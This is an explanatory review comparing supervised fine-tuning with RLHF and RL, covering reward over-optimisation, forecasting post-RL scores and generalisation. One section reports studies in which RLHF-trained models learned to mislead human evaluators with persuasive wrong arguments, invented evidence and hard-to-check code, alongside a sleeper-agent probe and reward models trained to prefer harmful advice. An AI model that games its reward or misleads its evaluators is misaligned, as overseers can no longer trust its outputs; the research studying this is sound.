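RL also needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to improve or damage the gold score. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, with a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000. A developer who used best-of-n to find a safe KL distance and applied it to RL would stop training too early. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although RL reached a higher peak. A developer can therefore use best-of-n to predict that over-optimisation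 will happen in RL, but not the KL distance at which it starts.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to responses outside the proxy's training data, where patterns that used to indicate quality no longer do. An SFT experiment can easily miss this problem because its target responses stay fixed. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall.

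*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for DPO and related methods, so over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, the RL formula fitted these methods well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the fits don't show that DPO behaves more like RL than like best-of-n.

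*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further doesn't increase the gain. If the rule held exactly, ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful KL distance by only 2.3, and going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11%.

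Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variance in peak gain, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Best-of-n and RL gave the same pattern, but for RL they reweighted existing samples according to the formula for the RLHF optimum instead of training a policy. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a policy trained with PPO follows a different path from best-of-n.

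### When people are the ones misled

A gold reward model cannot reproduce the mistakes that people make. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check two models' answers before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs. Both models went through SFT and then PPO.

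For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers to such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

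The 35 evaluators for the story questions had three minutes per answer, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program. They did not know which model had produced each answer or program. In the table below, the error rate is the share of all judgements that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

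| Task and reward | Error rate before and after RLHF | False positive rate before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two unit tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. RL alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the flaws in the reward mattered too.

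The results for the story questions have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code gave neither reward model the story during RL. It also cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 before giving them to the policy. The cuts made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, according to an assessment by GPT-4o. Because the policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, the policy could learn little except to write persuasively.

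Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the reward hacking disappeared. In a further run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but again gave the policy only a shortened story and the reward model none of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains the low accuracy, but the change of model or the added reasoning may explain why the reward hacking disappeared.

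Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model, and they accept that RLHF can in principle teach a model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, since real evaluators can't check everything either. So the figures for the story questions are evidence about RLHF with a reward model that has no way to check the answer, and a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. This criticism applies less to the programming result, although the code cut off about a third of the problems. But the reward for programming came from unit tests, so that result provides little evidence about learned reward models.

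Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had worked on deliberately trained deception. Anthropic researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model organism fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that it scores a random flawed program above a random sound one. Chance is 50%. Wen and colleagues modified the probe to improve it and searched over its settings, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF.

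The detector clearly failed to transfer here, but the cause is uncertain. The sleeper agent produces flawed code when its trigger is present, and its activations may differ sharply then. A model that is simply wrong may have no internal signal that separates its wrong answers from its right ones. The comparison changed both the training method and the kind of failure, so it cannot show that RLHF itself makes probes fail.

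### Reward models trained to prefer harm

A reward model can also pick up broad faults from narrow data. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for medical or financial advice, with the harmful response marked as preferred. They then tested the models on 799 pairs that a different language model had written, covering eight kinds of advice.

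Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful response higher. After training on the medical pairs, it did so in an average of 86.0% of cases across the seven other kinds of advice, and after training on the financial pairs, the average was 97.3%. The lowest rate for any kind of advice was 55%, for relationship advice after medical training. A control model trained to score politer medical advice higher, with no harmful responses in its data, scored the harmful response higher in 9.5% of all test pairs.

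The change was less general than those averages suggest. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based model scored the harmful response higher in only 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. The problem was barely visible on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the model's overall score fell from 83.8 to about 79, still above that of the unmodified Qwen-based model.

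Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, which gives a direct comparison with SFT. They counted how often each language model assigned the harmful response a higher probability per token. For Llama, this share rose from 24.8% to about 55% with SFT and about 69% with DPO, while the reward model ended at 88% or more. The size of the gap is uncertain because the measures and starting points differ. The order of SFT and DPO was reversed when the language models wrote their own responses to open-ended prompts. SFT led to misaligned responses to 1.2% to 8% of prompts, and DPO led to none in 800.

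Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so they did not show that the preference for harm would pass to a policy. It plausibly could, because RL would reinforce harmful advice whenever the policy gave it. But if the policy almost never gave such advice, RL would have little to reinforce at first, as in the cheating example. Also, most of their results come from single training runs.

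### Which SFT findings this puts in doubt

Adding a reward model casts the most doubt on SFT findings about how much of a behaviour the data will produce. A flaw that is rare in the data and stays rare after SFT may still become common under RLHF, as the lists did. Similarly, even if 1,000 bad examples do little harm in SFT, 1,000 bad comparisons may not be safe in RLHF. Ranking preference datasets by running SFT on their preferred responses is also risky, because SFT ignores the rejected responses and so can't show which features a reward model would learn to reward.

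Human ratings need more careful interpretation after RLHF, even if they were accurate after SFT. RLHF favors responses that the reward model predicts people will approve of, so approval may rise faster than quality. A comparison of the two methods should include a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the same kind of rater. A detector that works on a model organism made with SFT needs a separate test on flaws that arose through RLHF.

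Using a learned reward model leaves other findings largely unaffected. Findings about distillation, for example, don't involve a reward model. Findings about the consequences of a learned behaviour are also less affected. The reward model influences whether the policy learns the behaviour and in what form, but if the form is the same, using a reward model is no particular reason to expect different consequences. The differences between SFT and RL in the previous section still apply.

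The amount of RLHF also matters, because a reward model's quirks are a much smaller obstacle to applying an SFT finding when RLHF has moved the policy only a short distance. At the strongest KL penalty shown for Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbot, the three kinds of reward model led to scores of 0.64, 0.68 and 0.76. At the weakest penalty, the scores ranged from −0.35 to 2.32.

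## Whether scores after supervised fine-tuning predict scores after reinforcement learning

A developer who has ten SFT recipes but can do only one RL run might test all ten SFT models and choose the highest scorer, assuming that the ranking will stay the same after RL.

Even within SFT, measures of progress can disagree. Developers often watch the validation loss, the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to example responses kept out of training. A rising validation loss is the usual sign of overfitting. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their SFT models began to overfit by this measure after one epoch, or pass through the data, but more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings. They trained for 16 epochs and used the reward model's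 scores to choose the final SFT model.

So people can increasingly prefer a model's responses even as the model gets worse at predicting the example responses. But the ratings were for the SFT models themselves, so they don't show which model would have been the best starting point for RLHF. The direct evidence on choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning comes from later experiments, nearly all of which used verifiable rewards.

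### Higher SFT scores, lower final scores

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether scores after SFT predict scores after RL in mathematics. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, which took more than a million GPU-hours. Each model went through SFT on solutions from stronger reasoning models, then RL with GRPO, using 16 sampled answers per question and an automatic answer check. They measured Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, averaged over seven benchmarks and 64 attempts per question.

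For Llama 3 8B, SFT scores explained 43% of the variance in scores after RL (R² = 0.43). Across the main experiments on Llama and Mistral models, the rank correlation between SFT and RL scores was between 0.69 and 0.78. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that the better of two randomly chosen SFT models also scores higher after RL about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But developers often have to choose between recipes with similar SFT scores, where the success rate would be lower.

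SFT scores were particularly misleading when models trained repeatedly on the same examples. Mistral NeMo 12B scored higher after eight epochs of SFT than after two, but visibly lower after RL. Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated data scored about 5% lower on the MATH-500 benchmark after SFT than those trained on repeated data, but about 6% higher after RL. However, with the same SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually produced higher scores than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

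Short examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones, but often led to lower scores after RL. One of these short solutions is about 700 tokens long, while the longest solutions run to about 8,000. According to Kang and colleagues, short solutions are easier to learn because they are closer to what the model already writes, but they do less to prepare it for RL. This is a problem for data-selection methods that favour easy-to-learn examples.

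How well the plan works also depends on the model. Training Mistral on more examples raised its scores both before and after RL. For Qwen3 4B, more examples substantially raised the SFT score but did not change the final score. Repeating the data lowered Qwen3's final score, even though its SFT score stayed far above the base model's. In some cases, RL after SFT gave substantially worse results than RL on the base model without SFT. Qwen3's best final scores came from SFT on the longest solutions, or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest.

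### Forecasting from validation loss

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements of the SFT model that would predict its score after RL better than its accuracy before RL does. One was validation loss, the loss on held-out SFT examples. As they trained for more epochs, accuracy kept rising, but validation loss eventually rose too, and models with a higher loss gained less from RL.

A likely reason is that the loss penalises overconfidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a held-out solution takes a sensible step other than the model's usual one. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the total loss. If repeated training has reduced that probability to 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The model may still solve the problem by its usual method, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. But during RL it will sample fewer alternatives on problems where that method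 fails.

SFT shouldn't necessarily stop as soon as the validation loss starts to rise. The final score is the SFT score plus the gain from RL, and extra epochs can raise the SFT score while reducing that gain. For Mistral, the final score stopped improving after about two epochs, while the SFT score kept rising until about four. InstructGPT's 16 epochs may have been a poor choice for a model about to go through RL, even if they may have suited an SFT model that people would use directly.

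Validation loss is useful only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data. If one model is trained on short solutions and another on long ones, each will tend to have a lower loss on held-out solutions of the length it was trained on.

### Forecasting from Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

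Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so Pass@2 is 50%. Averaging over problems gives the benchmark score. Kang and colleagues used k = 64 and estimated it from 256 answers per problem.

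Pass@k at large k matters because GRPO learns only from groups with both correct and incorrect answers. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a group of G answers is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Here are two imaginary models tested on the same ten problems, with G = 16:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each problem in one attempt | 90% on five, 0% on five | 80% on four, 5% on six |
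| Pass@1 | 45% | 35% |
| Pass@64 | 50% | 98% |
| Groups with both correct and incorrect answers | 41% | 72% |

Model A has the higher SFT score, but on half of the problems it never produces a correct answer for RL to reinforce. Model B solves each problem some of the time. If RL only made each model reliable on the problems it can already solve, Model A would reach 50% and Model B would reach 100%.

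Pass@k has to measure complete solutions, because a model may be able to perform every step of a solution and still be unable to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with three small models on synthetic tasks that combine several simple operations. Models that performed each operation reliably could still fail to improve during RL if they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of SFT on combining the operations enabled the models to produce complete solutions, and RL then brought substantial gains.

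With a large k, a model can also score well by guessing. A model that guesses at random has a Pass@64 of 99.9% if the answer is a single digit, and about 6% if it is a whole number from 0 to 999. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of the correct answers and reporting how many were reached by invalid means.

### How much the forecasts improve

Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to some of the SFT models, used it to predict the final scores of the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final scores and, in brackets, the R² for the models left out of the fit.

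| What varied in SFT | Model | Prediction from Pass@1 | Prediction from validation loss | Prediction from Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.94 (0.88) | 0.95 (0.87) |
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.90 (0.79) | 0.92 (0.57) |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 (0.58) | – | 0.94 (0.92) |
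| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 (0.73) | – | 0.98 (0.98) |

By the same calculation as before, a rank correlation of 0.95 would put about 90% of random pairs in the right order. The exact improvement is uncertain, because each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models and the R² values varied a lot between splits. For example, the 0.29 for Mistral has a reported error of ±0.38. The final scores are also the best result from at least four RL runs per recipe, which hides much of the run-to-run spread. Kang and colleagues did not test the predictors on Qwen3, the model for which SFT scores were most misleading, because its final scores were too close together.

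To rank recipes without any RL runs, Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding models with both a lower score and a higher validation loss than another candidate, then comparing the rest by Pass@k. Predicting the final score requires a few RL runs to fit the line. In the experiments on choice of examples, a line fitted to only three Llama models predicted the others' final scores with an R² of 0.89 using Pass@64, against 0.40 using Pass@1. Sampling hundreds of long answers per problem takes a lot of compute, but each of their RL runs took up to five days on eight GPUs.

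### When the SFT loss itself changes

Kang and colleagues varied the data and the length of training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compared different SFT losses. They trained Qwen3 models on logic puzzles from SynLogic, a generator of puzzles with automatic checks, then gave every model the same GRPO training. One loss, TopLogP, ignores tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. BottomLogP ignores the likely ones. These are the Pass@1 scores:

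| SFT loss | 1.7B, after SFT | 1.7B, after RL | 4B, after SFT | 4B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 22.5% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| TopLogP | 20.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| BottomLogP | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.3% |

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT and TopLogP scored about the same before RL, but TopLogP finished 20 points behind. Ordinary SFT with a light KL penalty scored 10.0% before RL and 42.8% afterwards. The better method also depended on model size, as TopLogP finished well ahead of ordinary SFT at 4 billion parameters.

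Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles. With one attempt at each puzzle, sampling error alone would be about 4.5 points for a score near 20%. This error is too small to explain the 20-point gap, though differences between training runs could have contributed to it.

Pass@k after SFT did not predict the final scores either. The SFT loss with the highest Pass@128, at 60.0%, led to a final score of 21.3%, while ordinary SFT had a Pass@128 of 20.0% and a final score of 30.0%. But ordinary SFT had a Pass@8 of 27.5%, higher than its Pass@128, and Pass@k cannot fall as k rises if the model, puzzles and sampling settings stay the same. The results are a reason to doubt that Pass@k can be used to compare different SFT losses, but they are too erratic to show that it can't.

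### SFT designed to prepare for RL

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch between the SFT data and what the model writes during RL. A stronger model's solution may contain a good first step followed by a continuation that the student would almost never write. Ordinary SFT still teaches the first step, but during RL the student follows that step with its own continuation, which may not reach a solution.

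Their method, PEAR, gives each token a weight based on the rest of the solution. For the token at position t in a solution of T tokens, the weight is

G_t = γ^(T − t) × ∏ π(y_j) / π_data(y_j), multiplied over every later position j

π is the model in training, π_data is the model that wrote the solution, each probability depends on the preceding text, and γ is 0.999. If two tokens remain, and π_data gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while π gives them 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.72, or about 0.08. The current token then counts about a twelfth as much as in ordinary SFT. PEAR also limits each ratio and the final weight to keep training stable.

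After GRPO on mathematics, average accuracy was higher with PEAR than with ordinary SFT, at 43% versus 39% for Qwen3 4B and 41% versus 35% for Qwen3 8B. The largest difference, 39% versus 14%, was for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its Pass@8 on the AIME 2025 competition was 35% with PEAR and 5% with ordinary SFT. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that this model's distribution was especially far from the one that produced the data. Ordinary SFT left it with far lower scores than the other models, so much of PEAR's advantage there may come from avoiding the damage ordinary SFT caused.

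They also ran SFT on one set of puzzles and RL on another set, Enigmata. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 2.8% after RL with no SFT, 13.1% with ordinary SFT first, and 38.3% with PEAR first. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the scores were 8.0%, 49.5% and 59.8%. Kang and colleagues had found that most SFT did little to improve the same 4-billion-parameter base model's final mathematics scores. How much SFT helps before RL may therefore depend on whether the model can already find solutions to the task, which Qwen3 probably could for mathematics but not for these puzzles.

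PEAR gives more weight to text that the student might write itself. It keeps the same solutions as ordinary SFT and changes only how much each token counts, so the student still trains on the hard problems. The poor results from short, familiar solutions need not conflict with this approach, because those solutions also came with easier reasoning.

Some improvements from SFT persist through RL. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to keep SFT from disturbing the structure of the pretrained weights. Its models usually led on unfamiliar tasks after SFT and had the best average scores on them after RL with DAPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. A competing method often gained more during RL, but not enough to catch up. In *PriFT* (2026), an alternative loss called DFT produced a stronger SFT model than ordinary SFT but gained less from RL. PriFT's own method produced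 strong SFT models that kept improving during RL, and on Qwen3 8B one version finished 4.98 points ahead of the best baseline in average accuracy.

These results fit Kang and colleagues' finding that scores after SFT correlate with scores after RL, but imperfectly. A good SFT score is no reason to reject a recipe, but choosing a recipe for its score is risky if the score came from repetition, easy examples or a narrower range of answers.

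### Selecting diverse solutions

If RL needs varied attempts, a developer can also supply them through the choice of SFT data. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected two equal-sized sets of solutions from each of several large pools of model-written solutions, one with varied reasoning and the other with similar reasoning. They then fine-tuned on each set and applied RL, using the same procedures for both.

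Their selector uses fixed rules to split a solution into steps and label each one, for example as computation, verification or backtracking. It turns the frequency and order of the steps into a list of numbers. To build the diverse set, it groups similar solutions into clusters and, within each cluster, repeatedly adds the solution farthest from those already chosen. The similar set consists of the solutions nearest the centre of the pool.

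After RL on puzzles, OLMo 3 7B's Pass@8 on puzzle types that appeared in RL but not in SFT was 16.9 points higher when SFT had used the diverse set. In a larger comparison with eight attempts per puzzle, the model trained on the diverse set solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. On ten mathematics benchmarks, the diverse set raised a Qwen3 4B model's Pass@8 by 3.39 to 6.17 points, depending on the size of the SFT set. A single model wrote all the candidate solutions in that experiment, so the advantage didn't depend on mixing solutions from several models.

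Measurements before RL support the idea that diversity creates more mixed groups. Zhang, Wu and Li sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics prompts. OLMo gave both correct and incorrect answers on 54.7% of prompts after SFT on the diverse set and 46.9% after SFT on the similar set, even though its mean accuracy was slightly lower after the diverse set. However, the difference amounts to only five prompts.

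The similar set is also an unusually bad alternative, since few developers would choose solutions that all use similar reasoning. On three public datasets, the diverse set beat the similar one by 4.9 to 18.5 points of average mathematics accuracy. Compared with random selection and several other selection methods, the selector improved mean scores across all benchmarks by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%. These smaller gains are a better guide to what a developer would see. Most of the comparisons used one training run per condition, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed. But the method takes little compute, and selecting from about 2.1 million solutions took three hours on one CPU machine.

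### Other tasks and human preferences

Most of this evidence comes from training with GRPO or a similar algorithm on mathematics and logic puzzles, where answers can be checked automatically. Kang and colleagues' largest model had 12 billion parameters, and the models in the studies of PEAR and diverse selection had at most 8 billion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried PEAR on instruction following, where it raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's final score on the IF-Eval benchmark from 37.3% to 57.7%. They left learned reward models to future work.

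The closest evidence on preference training comes from DPO. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on general conversations, then on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. Lowering the SFT learning rate improved results after DPO as well, in one case raising the win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%. But the final win rates alone don't show whether SFT scores would have predicted the improvement.

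More SFT can also help. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that detect security flaws in code, compared DPO starting from a one-epoch SFT model with DPO starting from a five-epoch one. The main accuracy measure was 34.9% higher, in relative terms, with the five-epoch start. This doesn't contradict the results on repetition in mathematics, because DPO gets its responses from a dataset, so a model that has lost some variety can still learn from responses it would no longer write.

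RLHF with a reward model differs from both cases. The policy samples its own responses, as in GRPO with an answer check, but the rewards within a group will rarely be identical, so RL can make progress even when none of the responses is good. This should weaken the main reason Pass@k predicts success with answer checks. SFT could still hold RLHF back if it makes a model's responses too uniform, because the best response in each group would be little better than the rest.

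Many RLHF tasks also have no single correct answer, so Pass@k isn't defined for them. A natural substitute is the best reward among k sampled responses, preferably scored by a reward model that isn't used in training. It is not yet known whether this would predict results after RLHF better than the SFT model's average reward does. Until someone tests it, a developer choosing an SFT recipe for RLHF has little basis for trusting either measure without running RLHF from at least a few of the candidates.

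## Generalisation and forgetting under each method

A model can do well on its training task and still fail when the rules or the setting change slightly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that SFT is especially prone to this failure. If they are right, SFT experiments will understate how well skills generalise after RL and overstate how much RL harms other abilities.

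### The experiments behind the slogan

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through real streets. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

They then tested the models under different rules. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. For navigation, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with turns such as "slightly left". Two further tests changed only the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

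Chu and colleagues started every run from an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had already had some SFT. They then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. The RL runs used PPO, with rewards from an automatic checker.

| Change in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
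| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for direction words show the accuracy of individual steps. RL did better than SFT in all six tests. When the rules changed, most of the gap came from SFT making the model worse. In text navigation, for example, SFT's decline accounts for 79.5 of the 90.5 points between the two methods. When the images changed, RL improved the model substantially, and in the card game it also made the model better at recognising the cards.

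Some of RL's advantage may come from the checker's feedback, which the model could read and use to revise its answer. RL raised accuracy under the new card values by 5.99 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round and the same compute.

RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. Without any SFT, the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not score, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

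### Training on a single set of instructions

A model could fit the card game's training data by reading the card values from the prompt, or by ignoring the prompt and always counting a king as 10. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested which habit SFT teaches. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

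As in the original experiments, SFT models' scores usually fell to near zero when the instructions changed. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version of each test. In one, the instructions were to answer with numbers instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the scorer accepted only the original words. On Sokoban, the SFT models did nearly as well on the fake tests as on the normal ones. They could still solve the puzzles but did not follow the new instructions.

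Varying the instructions during training largely fixed this. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four moves with random words and explained those words in the prompt. The models then did much better with unfamiliar instructions, and their success on the fake tests collapsed, as it should have.

Harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, also required training on worked reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines, which used GRPO. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same task. The result shows that SFT can pass on a general skill, but RL may have produced that skill.

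RL also used a single set of rules in the original experiments, but it didn't teach the same bad habit. A likely reason is that RL reinforces the model's own answers. If the model already reads the card values from the prompt, that approach earns the reward, so RL is unlikely to replace it. SFT makes the given answer more likely by whatever route is easiest, which can include teaching the model to ignore an instruction that never changes.

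Small changes to SFT data can greatly affect generalisation. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment on boxing final answers, a model trained on the worked solutions alone boxed only 10.3% of its answers outside mathematics. Stating the rule in the training data raised this to 94.5%. Adding a neutral sentence instead raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. When an SFT experiment finds no generalisation, the result may therefore be due more to the wording of its examples than to SFT itself.

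### Training length, data quality and model capability

Stopping training too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, Qwen3 14B was much better at mathematics, but its results elsewhere were mixed and it was worse at following instructions. Results like these are the usual evidence that SFT doesn't generalise.

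After eight passes, the same model had improved well beyond mathematics:

| Test | Before SFT | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% |

Scores on several tests fell before they rose. During the dip, the model wrote very long responses and kept exploring unproductive ideas. Later its responses became shorter and more accurate.

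With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, training on 2,500 examples eight times gave a higher science score (59.9%) than training on 20,000 examples once (46.8%). Kang and colleagues' results showed that such repetition does not necessarily prepare a model well for RL. Ren and colleagues' model got worse at most tasks, including mathematics, after very aggressive training with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate.

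The quality of the solutions mattered too. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath, which has lower-quality solutions, reduced its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training it on long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised its science score to 53.0%. Habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake seem to carry over between subjects. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the useful habits.

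Unwanted changes also generalise. After Ren and colleagues trained models on long reasoning, the models complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. The increase was much smaller when the training data included only the final solutions.

These experiments show that SFT can generalise widely. They had no matching RL runs, so they can't show whether RL would have generalised further.

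### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Comparisons of SFT and RL often use the same problems for both, but RL trains the model on many more responses. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. Their RL runs used GRPO with eight responses per problem and an automatic answer check. RL raised the average score on reasoning tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

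SFT with one correct response per problem did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tests. Hou and colleagues then used as many correct responses for SFT as RL had used, about 39,000, and SFT nearly matched RL. When they added about 98,000 incorrect responses to equal the total used in RL, SFT fully matched it. Incorrect responses may help because they often contain sound intermediate steps.

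Responses from the RL-trained model also worked better as SFT data than those from Qwen3 14B, even though Qwen3 14B is a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B, and SFT on it generalised better than RL. This is useful for a developer who wants to copy the results of RL into another model, but someone who uses SFT to avoid the cost of RL would not have those responses.

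Answer formatting may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7% and one of the SFT models scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model probably wasn't giving its answers in a form the scorer recognised.

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each response and found 138 in all. Datasets with more responses per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and successfully on MMLU-Pro. Larger datasets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the rare methods caused the improvement.

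They also proved a theorem about coverage in a highly simplified setting. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own method and its own clue in the question. Training questions contain all the clues, and any correct answer is acceptable. A test question contains only one clue, and only the matching answer counts. In the SFT data, one method for each question is common and the rest are rare. For large K:

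- After RL, the error rate on test questions is at most of order 1/K³, whichever methods they require.
- After SFT, the same holds if each method required by the test accounts for at least 1/log K of the training answers to its question.
- If each required method accounts for at most 1/K of the training answers, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

The proof assumes a model with one attention layer and a single training step. The model can already match each clue to its answer and only has to learn which parts of the question to attend to. RL maximises the exact expected reward, with no KL penalty and no random sampling.

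These assumptions favour RL. The simplified model starts with no preference among the methods, so RL can easily teach it all of them equally. A real language model starts with strong preferences, and when the methods earn equal rewards, RL doesn't push the model to even them out.

The guarantee for SFT is also narrow. With K = 100 methods, it covers only those that account for at least about 22% of the training answers, so it can cover at most four. Drawing more responses from the same source makes rare methods more likely to appear, but doesn't raise their expected share. The theorem therefore supports the idea that coverage matters, but doesn't prove that a larger dataset will let SFT match RL.

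### Comparisons that still favour RL

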